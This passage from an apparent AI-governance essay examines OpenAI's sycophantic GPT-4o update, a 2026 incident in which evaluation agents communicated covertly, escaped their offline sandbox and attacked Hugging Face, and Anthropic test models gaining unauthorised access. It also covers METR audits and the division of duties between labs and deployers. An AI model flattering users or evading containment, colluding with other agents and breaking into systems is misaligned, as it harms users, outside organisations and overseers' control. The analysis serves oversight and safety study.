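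The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. In one of them, OpenAI trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. Leveson's accidents likewise resulted from combining parts that had passed their own tests.

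The complete update did well on the standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No release test measured flattery, so the testers had no figures to support their impression, and managers had to weigh a vague warning against good results. They launched the update, which OpenAI now calls the wrong decision.

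A larger trial might not have helped. Suppose 10,000 people try an update, ten of them are in a personal crisis, and the model praises each one's reckless plan. All ten might give the answer a thumbs-up, so the trial would include the people harmed by the update but record them as satisfied. OpenAI measured whether users liked an answer when it needed to know whether the answer was good for them, which is a case of misspecification. In its first statement, reposted on the company's forum, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

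OpenAI said that people's use of ChatGPT had also changed, with many more asking for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. It already had researchers working on emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process. Bank A had a similar gap, since its manager of data science knew that nobody evaluated how analysts interacted with the model. ChatGPT differs in scale. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users and acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit all of them.

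OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. It also planned an extra testing phase with volunteers. These changes address the causes OpenAI identified, but its account includes no figures on how many people the update harmed, and so no baseline for judging whether later versions are safer.

The case also matters for organisations whose staff use ChatGPT at work. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. An office that had carefully tested ChatGPT in March would have been using a different model by the end of April, much as Bank A's data could change without any governance check. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

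### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and parts of OpenAI's own research network. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to get past the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

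OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several organisational safeguards that were missing or too weak:

- OpenAI did not apply the protections it gives customers, such as automatic reviews of an agent's actions, because it wanted to measure what the models could do.
- It already had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not this evaluation.
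- One team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was.
- The rules did not make clear enough when staff should escalate a warning, who could stop a test and who could approve restarting it.
- No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents had too little encouragement to give up. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another.

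OpenAI staff had a chance to intervene two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June led responders to the agents' message board, but they decided the evaluation could continue. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July.

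OpenAI estimates that its monitoring programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is for the version in use after the incident, so it may overstate how well the version available in July would have done. OpenAI also found that its customer protections could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. Even a reduction that large might not be enough when many agents run at once. If it cut each agent's chance of breaking out from 10% to 0.1%, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent agents broke out. In July, the agents also shared what they discovered.

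OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which its more capable models use software tools. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI also held back its largest training run while it checked its safeguards. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) cites researchers who doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

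Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that companies had done it for years. The models had become more capable while the procedure stayed much the same, so a test that was once safe became hazardous. This is dynamic change, but it came from the developer's own progress rather than a shift in the outside world.

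Anthropic had a similar gap. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. These models too ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. Anthropic missed one of the cases, from January, when it first searched about 141,000 test records. Assembling records to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, led it to find the case in August.

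These incidents support Dobbe and Wolters's main finding, because the laboratories had strong controls on the models they released and much weaker ones elsewhere. They fit Dobbe's later argument less well, since an internal evaluation has a defined purpose and known participants, and OpenAI could have analysed it for hazards. The incidents also extend the idea of adaptation, because the agents at OpenAI, not the staff, turned ordinary research software into a message board.

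### What outside reviewers could see

Companies that investigate their own failures decide what to disclose, so outside investigations matter a great deal. METR (2026) sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research organisation, to OpenAI for a total of six days. They concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, so readers must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the earlier warnings and the later break-in to its network. The Decoder reported that METR has since asked AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

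METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. It judged that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low (METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

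The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. Anthropic then gave METR much better access. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reported that six METR staff could use internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their analysis.

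METR used this access for two publications in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set. A threshold protects people only if someone notices when a model crosses it, and here Anthropic and METR could disagree about the same models.

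The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives METR's conclusions but omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could help competitors. METR was able to list what it could not discuss, which is more than most auditors of algorithms have offered. Still, the public mostly has to trust this better-informed review, whereas it could largely check the one METR wrote with little access.

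The US government wants more companies to accept outside scrutiny. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for the companies' internal controls and reviews by their boards are due in January. The auditors may therefore start work before they have an agreed standard. The accord that sets these deadlines is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

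New York's hiring law is a reason for caution, because its vague definitions let employers and auditors decide much of what an audit meant. Useful early signs would be whether the auditors can publish bad results without permission and whether they examine internal tests as well as released models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes the related complaint that Anthropic's framework requires external review of its risk reports only "in certain circumstances". Mowshowitz sees little reason ever to skip this review, since the reports do not delay a release.

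### What passes to deployers

METR's reviews concern catastrophic risks, and the December agreement covers companies that supply AI models or the chips they run on. Neither covers how a benefits office uses a language model. The table shows how the work is divided, based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions.

| Vulnerability | What laboratories do | What is left to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
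| Misspecification | Describe how the model should behave; set thresholds for dangerous abilities | Decide whether the model suits the task |
| Bias and error | Run general tests before release | Test the model on its own cases and for different groups |
| Interpretation | Test for flattery | Train reviewers and measure how many mistakes they catch |
| Performative behaviour | Treat users' ratings with more caution | Notice when claimants or customers change their behaviour |
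| Adaptation | Screen for dangerous uses | Find out what staff really use the model for |
| Dynamic change | Test and announce updates | Repeat its own tests after each update |
| Downstream impact | Trace and report security incidents | Trace mistaken outputs into files and other organisations |
| Accountability | Publish risk reports; admit some outside reviewers | Explain decisions and correct them |

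The laboratories best address bias, error and the dynamic change that they cause themselves. Deployers must handle almost all of the downstream impact and accountability to the people affected, since a laboratory cannot correct a claimant's file and usually does not know that the claimant exists.

This division of work is reasonable only if deployers do their share. Some smaller deployers regard compliance as the vendor's job, and the AI Act's main duties for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A deployer might also read a laboratory's long risk report and assume that someone has already checked the model for the deployer's intended use.

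A supervisor could test whether the practices carry over by randomly selecting organisations that use general-purpose models in decisions about people. It would ask each one for a list of permitted uses and compare the list with a sample of what staff had typed into the model. A large mismatch would show that staff were using the model in ways the organisation had not noticed. The supervisor would also ask for error rates from the organisation's own cases. General test scores from the model's developer would not count, because they are weak evidence of how well the model handles benefit claims or medical notes.

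When a laboratory announces a new version of a model, researchers could run a simpler test by counting how many of the sampled organisations repeat their checks before staff start using it. If 30 out of 100 did so, the share among all such organisations would probably be between 21% and 40%. Laboratories could help by keeping the old version available for a few months and publishing how many business customers used that time to test the new one.
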